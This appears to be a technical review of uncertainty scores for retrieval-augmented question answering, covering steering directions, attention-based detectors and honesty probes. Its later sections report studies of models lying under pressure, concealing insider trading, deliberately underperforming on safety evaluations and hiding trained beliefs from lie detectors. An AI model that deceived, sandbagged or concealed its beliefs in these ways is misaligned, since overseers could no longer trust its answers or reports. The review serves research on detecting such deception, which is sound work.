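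To find where the model chooses between its memory and the passage, they ran it on two prompts that differed only in the instruction, and copied the attention output at the last token from one run into the other. Copying the output from layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. When they switched the model from memory to the passage, the passage's answer had a low probability until after layer 24. This suggests that the earlier layers carry the choice of source and later layers bring in the matching answer.

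They then learned a single direction $u$ of length 1 at layer 16. They took the hidden state $h$ from one run and replaced only its component along $u$ with the component from the run with the opposite instruction, whose hidden state is $h'$:

$$\tilde h = h + (u \cdot h' - u \cdot h)\,u$$

Training adjusted $u$ until this swap made the model give the answer belonging to $h'$. After training, the component could be set directly, without a second run. Setting it to 6 made the model answer from the passage, and setting it to −6 made it answer from memory. For example, if $u = (1, 0)$ and $h = (1, 2)$, the state becomes $(6, 2)$ or $(-6, 2)$.

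With the instruction removed from the prompt, steering with this one number gave the fine-tuned model a pair accuracy of 83%, against 95% with the written instruction. Steering along the same direction gave 73% on the ordinary instruct model, which had not been trained on the task, well above that model's result with written instructions. Steering can therefore switch the model from either source to the other. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-7B v0.3. The method failed completely on the base version of Llama when the prompt contained no examples of the task. It worked best when the model could copy the answer straight from the passage, and less well when the passage supplied only one step of a calculation.

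The contrastive reliance direction comes from a similar pair of instructions, but Bakman and colleagues don't test whether moving a hidden state along it changes which source the model uses. Minder and colleagues used their direction to control answers, not to predict errors. Across models, a larger difference in values along $u$ between the two instructions went with higher pair accuracy (a correlation of 0.908), but this doesn't show whether the value for a single answer would predict an error. A simple way to test that would be to read $u \cdot h$ before each answer and compute its PRR. The experiment would start from a direction with a known effect on behaviour.

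### Attention to the passage

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, measure reliance from attention weights. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights. For each head and each new token, they divide the average attention per passage token by the sum of that average and the average per answer token written so far:

$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{\bar A_{\text{passage}}}{\bar A_{\text{passage}} + \bar A_{\text{answer}}}$$

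Suppose a head puts 60% of its attention on a passage of 20 tokens and 40% on five answer tokens. The average attention per token is 0.03 for the passage and 0.08 for the answer, so the ratio is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.08), or about 0.27. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so each token has 1,024 ratios. The detector averages each head's ratio over a stretch of text and feeds the averages into a logistic regression.

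Because the ratio uses averages, it depends on the length of the passage. If the passage in the example had 2,000 tokens and still received 60% of the attention, the ratio would fall from 0.27 to 0.004. A detector trained on short passages could therefore misclassify a long passage as ignored. Very short answers are also a problem. *LEMON* (2026), which reuses these ratios, sets the answer average to zero for the first token because there are no earlier answer tokens. Every head then has a ratio of 1, so the ratios contain no information about a one-token answer such as "Spain".

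Chuang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat's news summaries and its answers to questions from Google searches, and had GPT-4o mark the parts that the source text didn't support. They compared the ratios with probes on hidden states. In each cell below, the first AUROC is for a detector trained on question answering and the second for one trained on summaries:

| Test | Lookback ratios | Hidden state at layer 28 |
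|---|---|---|
| Marked spans, same task | 0.91, 0.89 | 0.91, 0.83 |
| Marked spans, other task | 0.85, 0.82 | 0.84, 0.85 |
| Eight-token windows, same task | 0.87, 0.85 | 0.97, 0.95 |
| Eight-token windows, other task | 0.66, 0.66 | 0.58, 0.59 |

The windows are the more realistic test, because a deployed detector isn't given the start and end of an error in advance. In that test, the hidden states did much better on the familiar task, and the ratios did better on the unfamiliar one, though their score of 0.66 is modest.

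The detector can also influence what the model writes. Chuang and colleagues had the model draft eight continuations of eight tokens each, kept the one the detector scored best, and repeated this until the text was finished. On a second set of news articles, the share of correct summaries rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. Because this method selects among drafts without changing the model's attention, it doesn't show that more attention to the passage would make the model use it.

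### Copying from the passage and drawing on stored knowledge

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) computes one score for the model's use of the passage and another for its use of knowledge stored in its parameters. Measuring attention to the passage isn't enough, because a model can attend strongly to the passage without using it in the answer, and low attention doesn't show what the model used instead.

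The *external context score* of an attention head measures how closely the model's current output resembles the parts of the passage the head attends to most. It is the cosine similarity between the hidden state of the current answer token and the average last-layer hidden state of the 10% of passage tokens that receive the most attention from the head.

The *parametric knowledge score* is computed for a feed-forward network, the component where earlier research locates much of a model's stored knowledge. Applying the model's output step to the hidden state just before and just after the network adds to it gives two token distributions. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them (the average KL divergence of each distribution from their midpoint). If a network lowers the probability of "Spain" from 80% to 40% and raises that of "Argentina" from 20% to 60%, the score is 0.086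 nats.

Sun and colleagues compared supported with unsupported responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat, using only passages that were accurate and relevant. In 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, the context score was higher on average for the supported responses. In the later layers, the parametric score was higher for the unsupported ones. Their analysis suggests that in most errors, the heads attended to the right text but the model lost the information while generating the response, so an attention ratio could miss these errors.

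The final detector adds the parametric scores of selected late layers and subtracts the context scores of selected heads, most of which tend to copy text. On human-annotated responses, its better version had an AUROC of 0.75 on Llama-2-7B, 0.82 on Llama-2-13B and 0.75 on Llama-3-8B, which was 0.02 to 0.04 above the best competing method for each model.

The two scores measure less than their names suggest. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric, so a network that raises "Spain" from 40% to 80% also scores 0.086. The score measures how much a network changes the prediction, whether or not the change comes from memory. The context score has a different problem with the football passage, where "Argentina" appears as the losing team. A wrong answer of "Argentina" could therefore resemble the attended text very closely.

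Sun and colleagues' interventions are less specific than those of Minder and colleagues. When they added noise to the attention of the copying heads or amplified the late feed-forward networks, the probability the model assigned to supported responses fell more than when they did the same to other heads and networks. These parts therefore matter for grounded text, but the test doesn't show that the model switched to a memorised answer. In a second experiment, they strengthened the copying heads and weakened the late networks whenever a token's score was high, and GPT-4o judged the resulting text somewhat more truthful.

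### How well each feature does alone

Bakman and colleagues report the PRR of each feature used as the whole uncertainty score, on a scale where 100 is perfect:

| Model | Feature | Qasper | HotpotQA | NarrativeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reliance | 43.6 | 38.8 | −16.9 |
| | Comprehension | 59.6 | 66.8 | 52.2 |
| Mistral-v0.3-7B | Reliance | 60.7 | 52.4 | 21.8 |
| | Comprehension | 27.4 | 52.3 | 21.4 |
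| Qwen2.5-7B | Reliance | 42.5 | 56.9 | 48.0 |
| | Comprehension | 33.5 | 61.8 | 56.9 |

The comprehension probe averages 48.0 over the nine combinations, and the reliance probe averages 38.6. The comprehension probe did best on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several passages, which fits a probe meant to measure comprehension.

Bakman and colleagues attribute the changes in which feature ranks first to the randomness of extracting directions from a small labelled sample. If they are right, another 256 examples could give a different order, so the table is not enough to conclude that Mistral's errors on scientific papers come from ignoring the paper and Llama's from misreading it. Repeating the extraction on several samples would show how much of the pattern is stable.

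The comprehension direction may also owe some of its success to how it is made. If the reference answer appended to the passage is "Spain", a model answer of "Spain" repeats it and "Argentina" contradicts it. The difference between the two prompts could therefore vary mainly with whether the model's answer matches the reference, and PCA finds the directions of greatest variation. The comprehension direction would then partly be a correctness probe whose labels come from the prompt. Appending a wrong answer to some passages would help separate the two effects, because a match would no longer imply that the model's answer is right.

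### Why reliance can rank worse than chance

The −16.9 for Llama on NarrativeQA is too low to be due to chance in the choice of test questions. With 1,000 answers, of which 30 to 50% are wrong, the PRR of a random score has a standard deviation of roughly 3 to 6 points, depending on the version of PRR. Wrong passages are also an unlikely cause, because the story determines which answers are right. Bakman and colleagues don't explain the result, but there are several possible explanations.

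The most natural explanation is that a model can rely entirely on a passage and still misread it. In a long story with dozens of characters, for example, it may pick the wrong name from the text. The same model might answer from memory mainly when it knows the story well, and then be right. Reliance on the passage would then be associated with errors.

The judge's labels may contribute. The judge can mark an answer as "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". For example, it can use "not attempted" when the model replies that the passage doesn't contain the answer. If evaluators count such replies as wrong, the replies add errors with high reliance, because the model gives them when it is trying to answer from the passage.

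The activation may also reflect things other than reliance, because the method subtracts much of the effect of subject and style only during extraction, not when it scores a new answer. Suppose using the passage adds 1 to the activation, while stories in old-fashioned English add 2 and are also harder. Wrong answers about the old stories will then score higher for reliance than right answers about modern ones.

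The choice of layer may also matter. If the directions had arbitrary signs, at least one of many layers should have had a positive PRR on the labelled examples, and the reversal on the test questions would mean that the layer chosen on those examples did not generalize. If every direction pointed toward more reliance and the score treated more reliance as less uncertainty, even the best layer could have had a negative PRR on the labelled examples. Publishing the PRR of every layer on both sets of questions would show which of these happened.

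A score that is reliably worse than chance is still useful, because reversing it gives a useful ranking. A combination with fitted weights can reverse the score automatically, but a developer who uses reliance alone needs labelled answers to find out whether to reverse it.

### Estimators that model the passage explicitly

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, ask how useful a passage is to a particular model. They give the model one passage at a time and compute

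$$\text{utility} = \frac{a + e}{2}$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not, and $e$ is a classifier's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how well the passage supports the answer. A passage that leads the model to "Spain" and supports it with $e = 0.9$ has a utility of 0.95. An unrelated passage with which the model still answers correctly from memory gets about 0.5. They then train a small network to predict utility from the question and passage alone. When the prompt contains several passages, the highest predicted utility serves as the confidence in the answer.

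Averaged over six datasets, utility had an AUROC of 0.78 for Gemma2-9B, 0.80 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.79 for Mistral-7B, compared with 0.70, 0.78 and 0.73 for P(True) with 20 examples in its prompt. The advantage was largest on questions about things that don't exist, where utility reached at least 0.80 and P(True) stayed below 0.7. On trivia questions with Llama, however, P(True) had the higher AUROC, 0.88 compared with 0.78. The comparison favours utility because its network trains on questions from the same dataset as the test.

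Ranking passages by support alone, regardless of whether the model answered correctly, lowered the average AUROC by about 0.08 for all three models. Support is therefore a weaker guide than the target model's record with similar passages. The main drawback is that the estimate ignores the answer, so "Spain" and "Argentina" get the same score. It is also computed for each passage separately, which could make two passages look useless when the answer requires both.

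Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, start from the problem that a supported answer can be false and an unsupported one true. They call an answer *faithful* if the passage implies it and estimate

$$P(\text{true}) = P(\text{faithful})\,P(\text{true} \mid \text{faithful}) + P(\text{unfaithful})\,P(\text{true} \mid \text{unfaithful})$$

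A separate small model, AlignScore, estimates whether the answer is faithful. For claims in long answers, the second factor comes from the claim's probability with the passage in the prompt, and the last factor comes from its probability without the passage. For short answers, both factors come from agreement among samples.

Suppose "Spain" is faithful with probability 0.95, and the other two estimates are 0.9 and 0.1. The result is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. "Argentina" is faithful with probability only 0.1, but an older model is confident in it from training, so the estimates might be 0.5 and 0.8, for a result of 0.77. Outdated knowledge gives the wrong answer a score almost as high as the right one. To correct this, Fadeeva and colleagues use labelled data to calibrate the estimates separately for faithful and unfaithful claims. If only 40% of the unsupported claims in which the model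 is highly confident turn out to be true, the 0.8 becomes 0.4 and the result drops to 0.41.

On short answers graded against known facts, the calibrated method had an average half-curve PRR of 0.54 on both Llama 3B and Llama 8B, and 0.48 on Falcon 3B. The best uncertainty score that needed no training was 0.01 to 0.02 lower on each model. On Gemma 12B, a general classifier trained on all the available uncertainty scores did slightly better than the calibrated method.

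The experiment with altered passages is more informative about reliance. On Llama 3B, AlignScore alone had a PRR of 0.21 with normal passages and 0.23 when half of them were replaced with unrelated text. When GPT-4o rewrote half of the passages to contain plausible false facts, the PRR fell to about zero, while the PRR for the probability of the answer without the passage rose from 0.25 to 0.41. Support from the passage stopped predicting correctness once many passages were false, and the model's memory became the better predictor, as the four cases imply.

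The full method scored 0.48 with the falsified passages, higher than semantic entropy at 0.45. But Fadeeva and colleagues had changed one component for this test so that it also judged faithful answers by their probability without the passage. A developer would need to suspect that the passages were unreliable before making the same change.

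## Probes of honesty

Honesty is the third feature in the feature-gap score and the hardest to connect with wrong answers. A model is honest if it states what it believes, even if that belief is false. A model that mixes up the winner and loser of the 2026 final and answers "Argentina" is being honest, so even a perfect honesty probe wouldn't flag the error.

### Lies and honest mistakes

To test honesty, researchers need a definition of "belief" that applies to a language model. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive, provided that it answers related questions consistently. A lie is a statement that differs from this belief and is intended to make the listener accept it as true. Accuracy is measured by comparing the belief with the facts. A model that lies about a false belief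 can therefore say something true by accident.

Each of the 1,500 examples in MASK pairs a prompt that gives the model a reason to state something false with separate, neutral prompts about the same fact. Many models from early 2025 contradicted their neutral answers when given such a reason. Ren and colleagues list the rate of lying for ten models, ranging from 26.6% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. When they later took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether it had lied, its reply matched their label in 83.6% of cases.

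Models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but also to lie more under pressure. Among 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

An honesty probe can still help find errors when the model knows the right answer but gives another. Bakman and colleagues justify their honesty feature this way, citing sycophancy, in which a model makes up an answer to please the user instead of admitting ignorance. But their standard prompt is a plain question about a passage, with no opinion for the model to agree with. MASK treats answers to similar neutral prompts as the model's beliefs. Most errors under such a prompt are presumably honest mistakes.

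### How representation engineering finds an honesty direction

Zou and colleagues extracted their honesty direction from true statements only. They gave a chat model each statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. On new examples, the resulting direction distinguished the two instructions more than 90% of the time. A direction that reflects only the instruction would also pass this test, so the result is limited evidence that theirs represents honesty.

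Zou and colleagues then looked at cases in which a model had an incentive to lie but no instruction to do so. Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, for example, admitted to copying homework in one scenario and denied killing a person in another, and its hidden states showed more of the dishonest pattern during the denial. They also built a simple lie detector by adding up the readings from the middle 20 layers at each token. It responded to deliberate lies, but also to hallucinations and to passages in which the model merely discussed the consequences of lying. These results are selected examples, and Zou and colleagues left a full evaluation to later work.

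The direction responds to hallucinations, which makes it promising for detecting errors but doubtful as a measure of honesty, because a model that hallucinates may have no better answer to withhold.

Zou and colleagues also changed models' answers by changing their hidden states. Adding the direction made a model that had been lying about the world's highest mountain answer correctly, and subtracting it made an honest model lie. They also tried the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, using directions derived from instructions to answer truthfully or untruthfully. A fixed direction raised the accuracy of Llama-2-13B-Chat from 35.9% to 42.4%. Recomputing the direction from the two prompts for each question raised it to 54.0% but took more than three times the computation. Asking the model to be more truthful had not worked, so the intervention did more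 than repeat the instruction.

Zou and colleagues also extracted a separate *truthfulness* direction by asking the model how truthful various answers were. On TruthfulQA, using this direction to choose among Llama-2-7B-Chat's answer options gave the right answer for 55 to 59% of questions, compared with only 31% when choosing the option with the highest probability. They attribute much of the gap to dishonesty, but a model can give a misconception a high probability because people write it often, without any intention to deceive. Still, the result suggests that a small model's hidden states can contain information about truth that its choice of answer doesn't reflect.

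*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) does not consistently distinguish honesty from truthfulness. It says that the direction obtained from instructions to be honest or to lie represents honesty, then calls it the truthfulness direction.

### What the honesty direction achieves alone

Bakman and colleagues report the following PRR values for the honesty direction as the whole uncertainty score:

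| Model | Qasper | HotpotQA | NarrativeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0 | 57.7 | 56.7 |
| Mistral-v0.3-7B | 51.4 | 54.9 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.9 | 35.1 | 44.2 |

The average for honesty is 50.2, slightly higher than for comprehension and much higher than for reliance. Honesty was the best single feature in five of the nine combinations, and its results varied the least.

These values are too high for a probe that detects only lies. Suppose a share $q$ of the wrong answers are lies and none of the right ones are. A perfect lie detector gives every lie a score of 1 and every other answer 0. A randomly chosen wrong answer then ranks above every right answer with probability $q$, and otherwise ties with all of them. Counting ties as half,

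$$\mathrm{AUROC} = q + \frac{1-q}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{PRR}_{\text{replacement}} = 2 \times \mathrm{AUROC} - 1 = q$$

Under replacement PRR, Llama's value on Qasper would require 62% of its mistakes about scientific papers to be lies. Bakman and colleagues' AUROC figures show that they didn't use this version of PRR, but the other versions require similar shares. If 40% of the answers are wrong, the share is 68% under retention PRR and 56% under half-curve PRR. Unless models lie about most of the passages they get wrong, the direction must be detecting something other than lies.

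### Truth, confidence or fit

The direction might track truth (whether the hidden state represents the answer as right), confidence, or *fit* (whether the answer follows the instruction before it). Fit is possible because the model reads the same fixed answer under both instructions. "Spain" follows the instruction to be honest and violates the instruction to lie, while "Argentina" does the reverse.

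A simple model shows what the extraction could pick up. Let $s$ be 1 after the instruction to be honest and −1 after the instruction to lie, and let $t$ be 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Suppose the hidden state is

$$h = \mu + s\,a + t\,b + s\,t\,f$$

where $\mu$ is a constant and $a$, $b$ and $f$ are the effects of the instruction, truth and fit. Subtracting the state under the lying instruction from the state under the honest one gives

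$$m = 2a + 2t\,f$$

The truth effect $b$ cancels because the answer is the same in both runs. If PCA subtracts the average difference, the remaining variation lies along $f$. Otherwise, the direction it finds may lie along $a$ or combine $a$ and $f$. In this simple model, the method can find a truth direction only if $a$ or $f$ happens to overlap with $b$.

A fit direction would still detect errors under the standard prompt. That prompt asks for a right answer, so $s$ is probably close to 1 and the hidden state is roughly $\mu + a + t(b+f)$. After an instruction to lie, it is $\mu - a + t(b-f)$. If the three effects are perpendicular and have length 1, the average reading for right answers minus the average for wrong ones is:

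| Direction | Standard prompt | Instruction to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, $b$ | 2 | 2 |
| Fit, $f$ | 2 | −2 |
| Instruction, $a$ | 0 | 0 |

Bakman and colleagues test the score only with the standard prompt, where truth and fit give the same result. The two would give opposite results if the model were instructed to lie.

Confidence is harder to separate from fit in this way, because an instruction to lie also makes a wrong answer more probable. But if the honesty direction tracks confidence, it should lose most of its value among answers the model is equally sure of. Researchers could test this by controlling for perplexity, as Braun and colleagues did for length.

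One of Zou and colleagues' examples fits the confidence explanation. A model playing a student truthfully reported a grade of D−, but for the letter grade, it assigned probabilities of 11%, 12%, 37% and 40% to A, B, C and D. They see this as a potential for dishonesty, but the model could equally have been uncertain about what the character would say.

For Mistral on HotpotQA, the honesty direction had a PRR of 54.9, compared with 28.8 for perplexity, so it doesn't just repeat the output probabilities. It may still measure confidence, though, because the hidden states may contain a better measure of confidence than perplexity. *CtrlA* (2024) extracts an honesty direction and a confidence direction by the same contrastive method, which would allow a more direct test. If the honesty direction still predicted errors after researchers removed its component along the confidence direction, it would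 have to contain something more than that kind of confidence.

Extracting the direction before the model reads an answer would help test whether the extraction depends on how well the fixed answers fit the instructions. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) contrasts "You are honest" with "You are dishonest" at the last token of the prompt, before any answer has obeyed or violated the instruction. If a direction from that position predicted errors equally well, that fit could not explain why the extraction worked.

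### Do models have a truth direction?

The truth explanation requires hidden states to represent truth in a way that carries over to new statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that existing probes failed to generalize in this way. They trained the network used in SAPLMA on hidden states from LLaMA 30B, using true and false statements about several topics. Its accuracy on scientific facts, a topic left out of training, was 81 to 83%, depending on the layer. Its accuracy on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", was only 37 to 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts to only 53 to 60%.

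Contrast-consistent search uses no labels to find a probe that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, with one of them close to 1. In tests on pairs of simple statements, its accuracy was only 50 to 57%, because it mostly learned which statement contained the negation. Contrasting "be honest" with "be a liar" carries a similar risk, since the most obvious difference between two prompts may not be the one the researcher wants.

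Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that better training data would solve the problem completely. Researchers can label only statements they know to be true or false, and on such statements "true" may coincide with "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online". A probe could learn any of these. A probe's accurate predictions also don't show what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who predicts share prices well by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong, so that the predictions are based on the uncle's information but don't express his views.

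On one account, a pattern in the hidden state represents truth only if it carries information about truth, the model uses it, and it can be wrong. The last condition creates a problem for the honesty feature. If the feature represented the model's belief that its answer is true, it would give the same reading for honest mistakes as for correct answers. A feature that detects those mistakes must reflect something that didn't stop the model from giving the answer.

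Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain why the earlier probes failed on negations. For a statement on topic $i$, they approximate the hidden state by

$$h \approx \mu_i + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

where $\tau$ is 1 for true and −1 for false, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction $t_G$ points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The other direction, $t_P$, reverses when the statement is negated.

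A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't tell the two apart and may learn their sum. On negated statements, truth moves the hidden state along $t_G - t_P$, so the probe's response to it is proportional to

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2$$

This is zero when the two directions have equal length and negative when $t_P$ is longer, which could explain accuracy below 50%.

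Training on both kinds of statement separates the directions. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, $t_G$ had an AUROC of 0.98, and a classifier based on it correctly classified 94% of statements about new topics. It also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on German translations. Bürger and colleagues found a similar structure in several other models, including Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. The kinds of model that Bakman and colleagues used therefore plausibly have a truth direction, although nobody has shown that their honesty direction points the same way. After removing both directions, Bürger and colleagues could still separate true from false statements about cities, but that separation didn't carry over to other topics. Probes can therefore easily learn features that track truth only within one topic.

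They also tested the classifier on role-play scenarios in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct sometimes lied. In one, an estate agent knows that a house has termites but tells the buyer it has no problem with bugs. In the matching scenario, the house has no infestation, so the same reply is true. Across 49 clear lies and 55 clear truthful replies, the classifier was right 94% of the time, although it was trained only on simple factual statements. Ordinary logistic regression was right 79% of the time.

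This is the most encouraging result for the truth explanation, because the termite example resembles contextual question answering. In both, the prompt contains the relevant fact, and the reply either agrees with it or contradicts it. But the model had the right information available when it lied. A model that misreads a passage may have no representation of the right answer, in which case it would represent its error as true.

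The model may also detect the error after writing the answer, because at later tokens it can compare the answer with the passage. The honesty score averages over the whole answer, so it could pick up this check. Models can often identify their own false statements when asked. Anthropic found that models classified their own statements as truthful or not with an average AUROC of 0.82, even though the tests included lies that researchers had trained the models to tell.

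### How lie probes do on new kinds of lies

The same ambiguity affects probes trained on lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes on Liars' Bench, a dataset of honest and lying replies from open models. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise answers correctly. This rule excludes honest mistakes, but it also means that every lie is both false and a response to an instruction to deceive, so a probe could succeed by detecting either the falsehood or the instruction. To check whether the probes detect lying in general, the audit also scores them in three other settings.

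*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar tests by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI systems for deception. They trained several kinds of probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then tested them on new tasks in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. Logistic regression was best at separating deceptive responses from unrelated text, but a probe could do this by detecting the topic of deception rather than deception itself. The comparison with honest responses to similar prompts therefore matters more, and the probes performed about equally well on it.

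In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a probe trained on role-play data transferred unevenly to other tasks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two versions of the insider-trading task and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. Selecting components of the hidden state by their interpretation raised the last figure to 0.662, and the best selection found by a greedy search raised it to 0.832. The hidden states therefore contained much more information about deliberate underperformance than the role-play probe could use.

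A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many cases when its threshold is set to allow few false positives. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed the actions of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's hidden states for signs that an agent had falsified something. The AUROC was 0.979, but the probe caught only 56.8% of the cases when its threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it flagged 1%. Since GLM only read the text, the probe must have detected signs of falsification in the text, not Gemini's decision to deceive. An honesty probe on a model's own answers might also detect signs in the text rather than a decision to deceive.

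Deception without a false statement is a problem for truth directions in particular, because a probe for false statements has nothing to detect. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, shows that some open models can reliably mislead without saying anything false. For example, if a user asks who won the 2026 final and the model replies only that Argentina played superbly to get there, the reply may suggest the wrong winner.

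*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against taking lie probes at face value. Cooney tested four detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts induced the models to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. He then tested them on 13 reasoning models that researchers had trained to hold hidden beliefs. He verified these beliefs in the models' written reasoning. The detectors based on hidden states or token probabilities all did much worse on these models. A judge that read the reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the verification had favoured beliefs that were visible in the reasoning.

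The drop suggests that success at detecting prompted lies depends partly on how the prompt induces them. This supports the instruction and fit explanations more than it supports a general ability to read beliefs. The drop doesn't rule out a truth direction, because training a model to conceal its beliefs may also change how its hidden states represent truth. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

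None of these experiments tests the honesty direction in the feature-gap score. Together they make it plausible that the direction tracks truth or fit, and possibly confidence as well, but they give little reason to think the score detects deliberate lies. Bakman and colleagues could distinguish truth from fit without running the models again, because their extraction already produces hidden states for right and wrong answers after the instruction to lie. If right answers still have higher readings along the honesty direction in those states, the direction tracks truth more than fit. If the order reverses, it mainly tracks fit, meaning whether the answer does what the prompt asks or how probable the prompt makes it.

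## How the feature-based score compares with other methods

Bakman and colleagues compared their three-feature score with 11 other uncertainty scores on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-v0.3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, all open models from 2024. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of Qasper, HotpotQA and NarrativeQA, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers. Methods that learn from correctness labels used 256 labelled answers, and methods that compare samples used five samples per question.

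The table gives PRR and then AUROC, both on a scale where 100 is perfect, for the feature-based score and five of the others:

| Model and dataset | Feature-based | SAPLMA | Lookback Lens | SAR | Semantic entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Qasper | 64.9 / 75.3 | 59.9 / 74.7 | – | 53.9 / 71.9 | 42.7 / 67.2 | 47.7 / 68.8 |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 66.6 / 78.0 | 53.0 / 72.8 | 53.3 / 73.4 | 53.5 / 71.7 | 47.6 / 69.0 | 50.8 / 69.9 |
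| Llama, NarrativeQA | 59.7 / 74.0 | 47.3 / 67.5 | – | 59.7 / 75.2 | 51.9 / 72.3 | 57.9 / 72.6 |
| Mistral, Qasper | 59.7 / 75.9 | 44.4 / 69.1 | – | 54.9 / 71.3 | 51.6 / 69.6 | 51.2 / 70.4 |
| Mistral, HotpotQA | 54.2 / 71.4 | 53.2 / 73.3 | 52.2 / 71.4 | 36.0 / 68.1 | 42.1 / 68.9 | 28.8 / 62.5 |
| Mistral, NarrativeQA | 38.5 / 65.1 | 53.8 / 71.3 | – | 51.0 / 70.9 | 54.4 / 75.1 | 43.0 / 67.8 |
| Qwen, Qasper | 58.5 / 73.3 | 59.1 / 75.2 | – | 45.1 / 67.4 | 41.4 / 67.1 | 42.7 / 66.9 |
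| Qwen, HotpotQA | 62.6 / 76.1 | 57.9 / 76.2 | 60.0 / 74.5 | 36.5 / 65.6 | 35.8 / 65.1 | 27.9 / 58.6 |
| Qwen, NarrativeQA | 51.0 / 70.7 | 45.1 / 68.8 | – | 48.5 / 69.0 | 47.5 / 69.5 | 42.3 / 65.2 |
| Average | 57.3 / 73.3 | 52.6 / 72.1 | – | 48.8 / 70.1 | 46.1 / 69.3 | 43.6 / 67.0 |

The feature-based score came first on PRR in six of the nine settings and tied with SAR for first in a seventh. It came second to SAPLMA for Qwen on Qasper, and ninth of 11 for Mistral on NarrativeQA. It came first on AUROC in only four settings. Bakman and colleagues claim that the score places first or second on both metrics in every setting except Mistral on NarrativeQA, but it also tied for third on AUROC for Mistral on HotpotQA.

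The reported gain of up to 13 PRR points comes from one setting, Llama on HotpotQA. In the other five settings where the feature-based score ranked first, it led the next-best method by 1 to 5 points.

Checking the answer against the passage worked surprisingly badly. MiniCheck had an average PRR of 36.6 and the judge model had 21.4. Both scored lower than perplexity, which doesn't measure whether the passage supports the answer. MiniCheck did worst on NarrativeQA's long stories.

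Lookback Lens has results only for HotpotQA because extracting all the attention weights for longer texts exceeded the memory of eight 40-gigabyte GPUs. In a model with 1,024 attention heads, a text of 32,000 tokens has about a trillion attention weights, which take up 2 terabytes. But the lookback ratio uses only the weights of the answer tokens, which take up about 1.3 gigabytes for a 20-token answer. Software that kept only those weights could have made the six missing comparisons possible. These comparisons matter because Lookback Lens came within 3 PRR points of the feature-based score on HotpotQA with both Mistral and Qwen.

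The comparison also leaves out three methods designed for retrieved passages: the correction by Soudani and colleagues, the passage utility of Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata, and the faithfulness-based estimate of Fadeeva and colleagues. Bakman and colleagues discuss all three as earlier work on the same problem.

### How much of the lead could be noise

Bakman and colleagues report one figure per setting and no error bars, but we can estimate the sampling error. If 400 of 1,000 answers are wrong, an AUROC of 75 has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Two scores tested on the same answers share part of that error. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between their AUROCs also has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Under these assumptions, the feature-based score's lead of 4.6 points for Llama on HotpotQA is probably real, while its leads of 0.6 for Llama on Qasper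 and Qwen on NarrativeQA could easily be chance. This estimate covers only the variation from the choice of test questions. Using a different set of 256 labelled answers to build the score would also change its directions, layers and weights.

The feature-based score beat SAPLMA in seven of nine settings by PRR and in five of nine by AUROC. Nine fair coin tosses would give seven or more heads 9% of the time, so the PRR result is only weak evidence that the feature-based score is better. The evidence that it beats SAR, which uses no labels, is stronger. By PRR, it won seven settings, tied one and lost one, with an average lead of 8.5 points.

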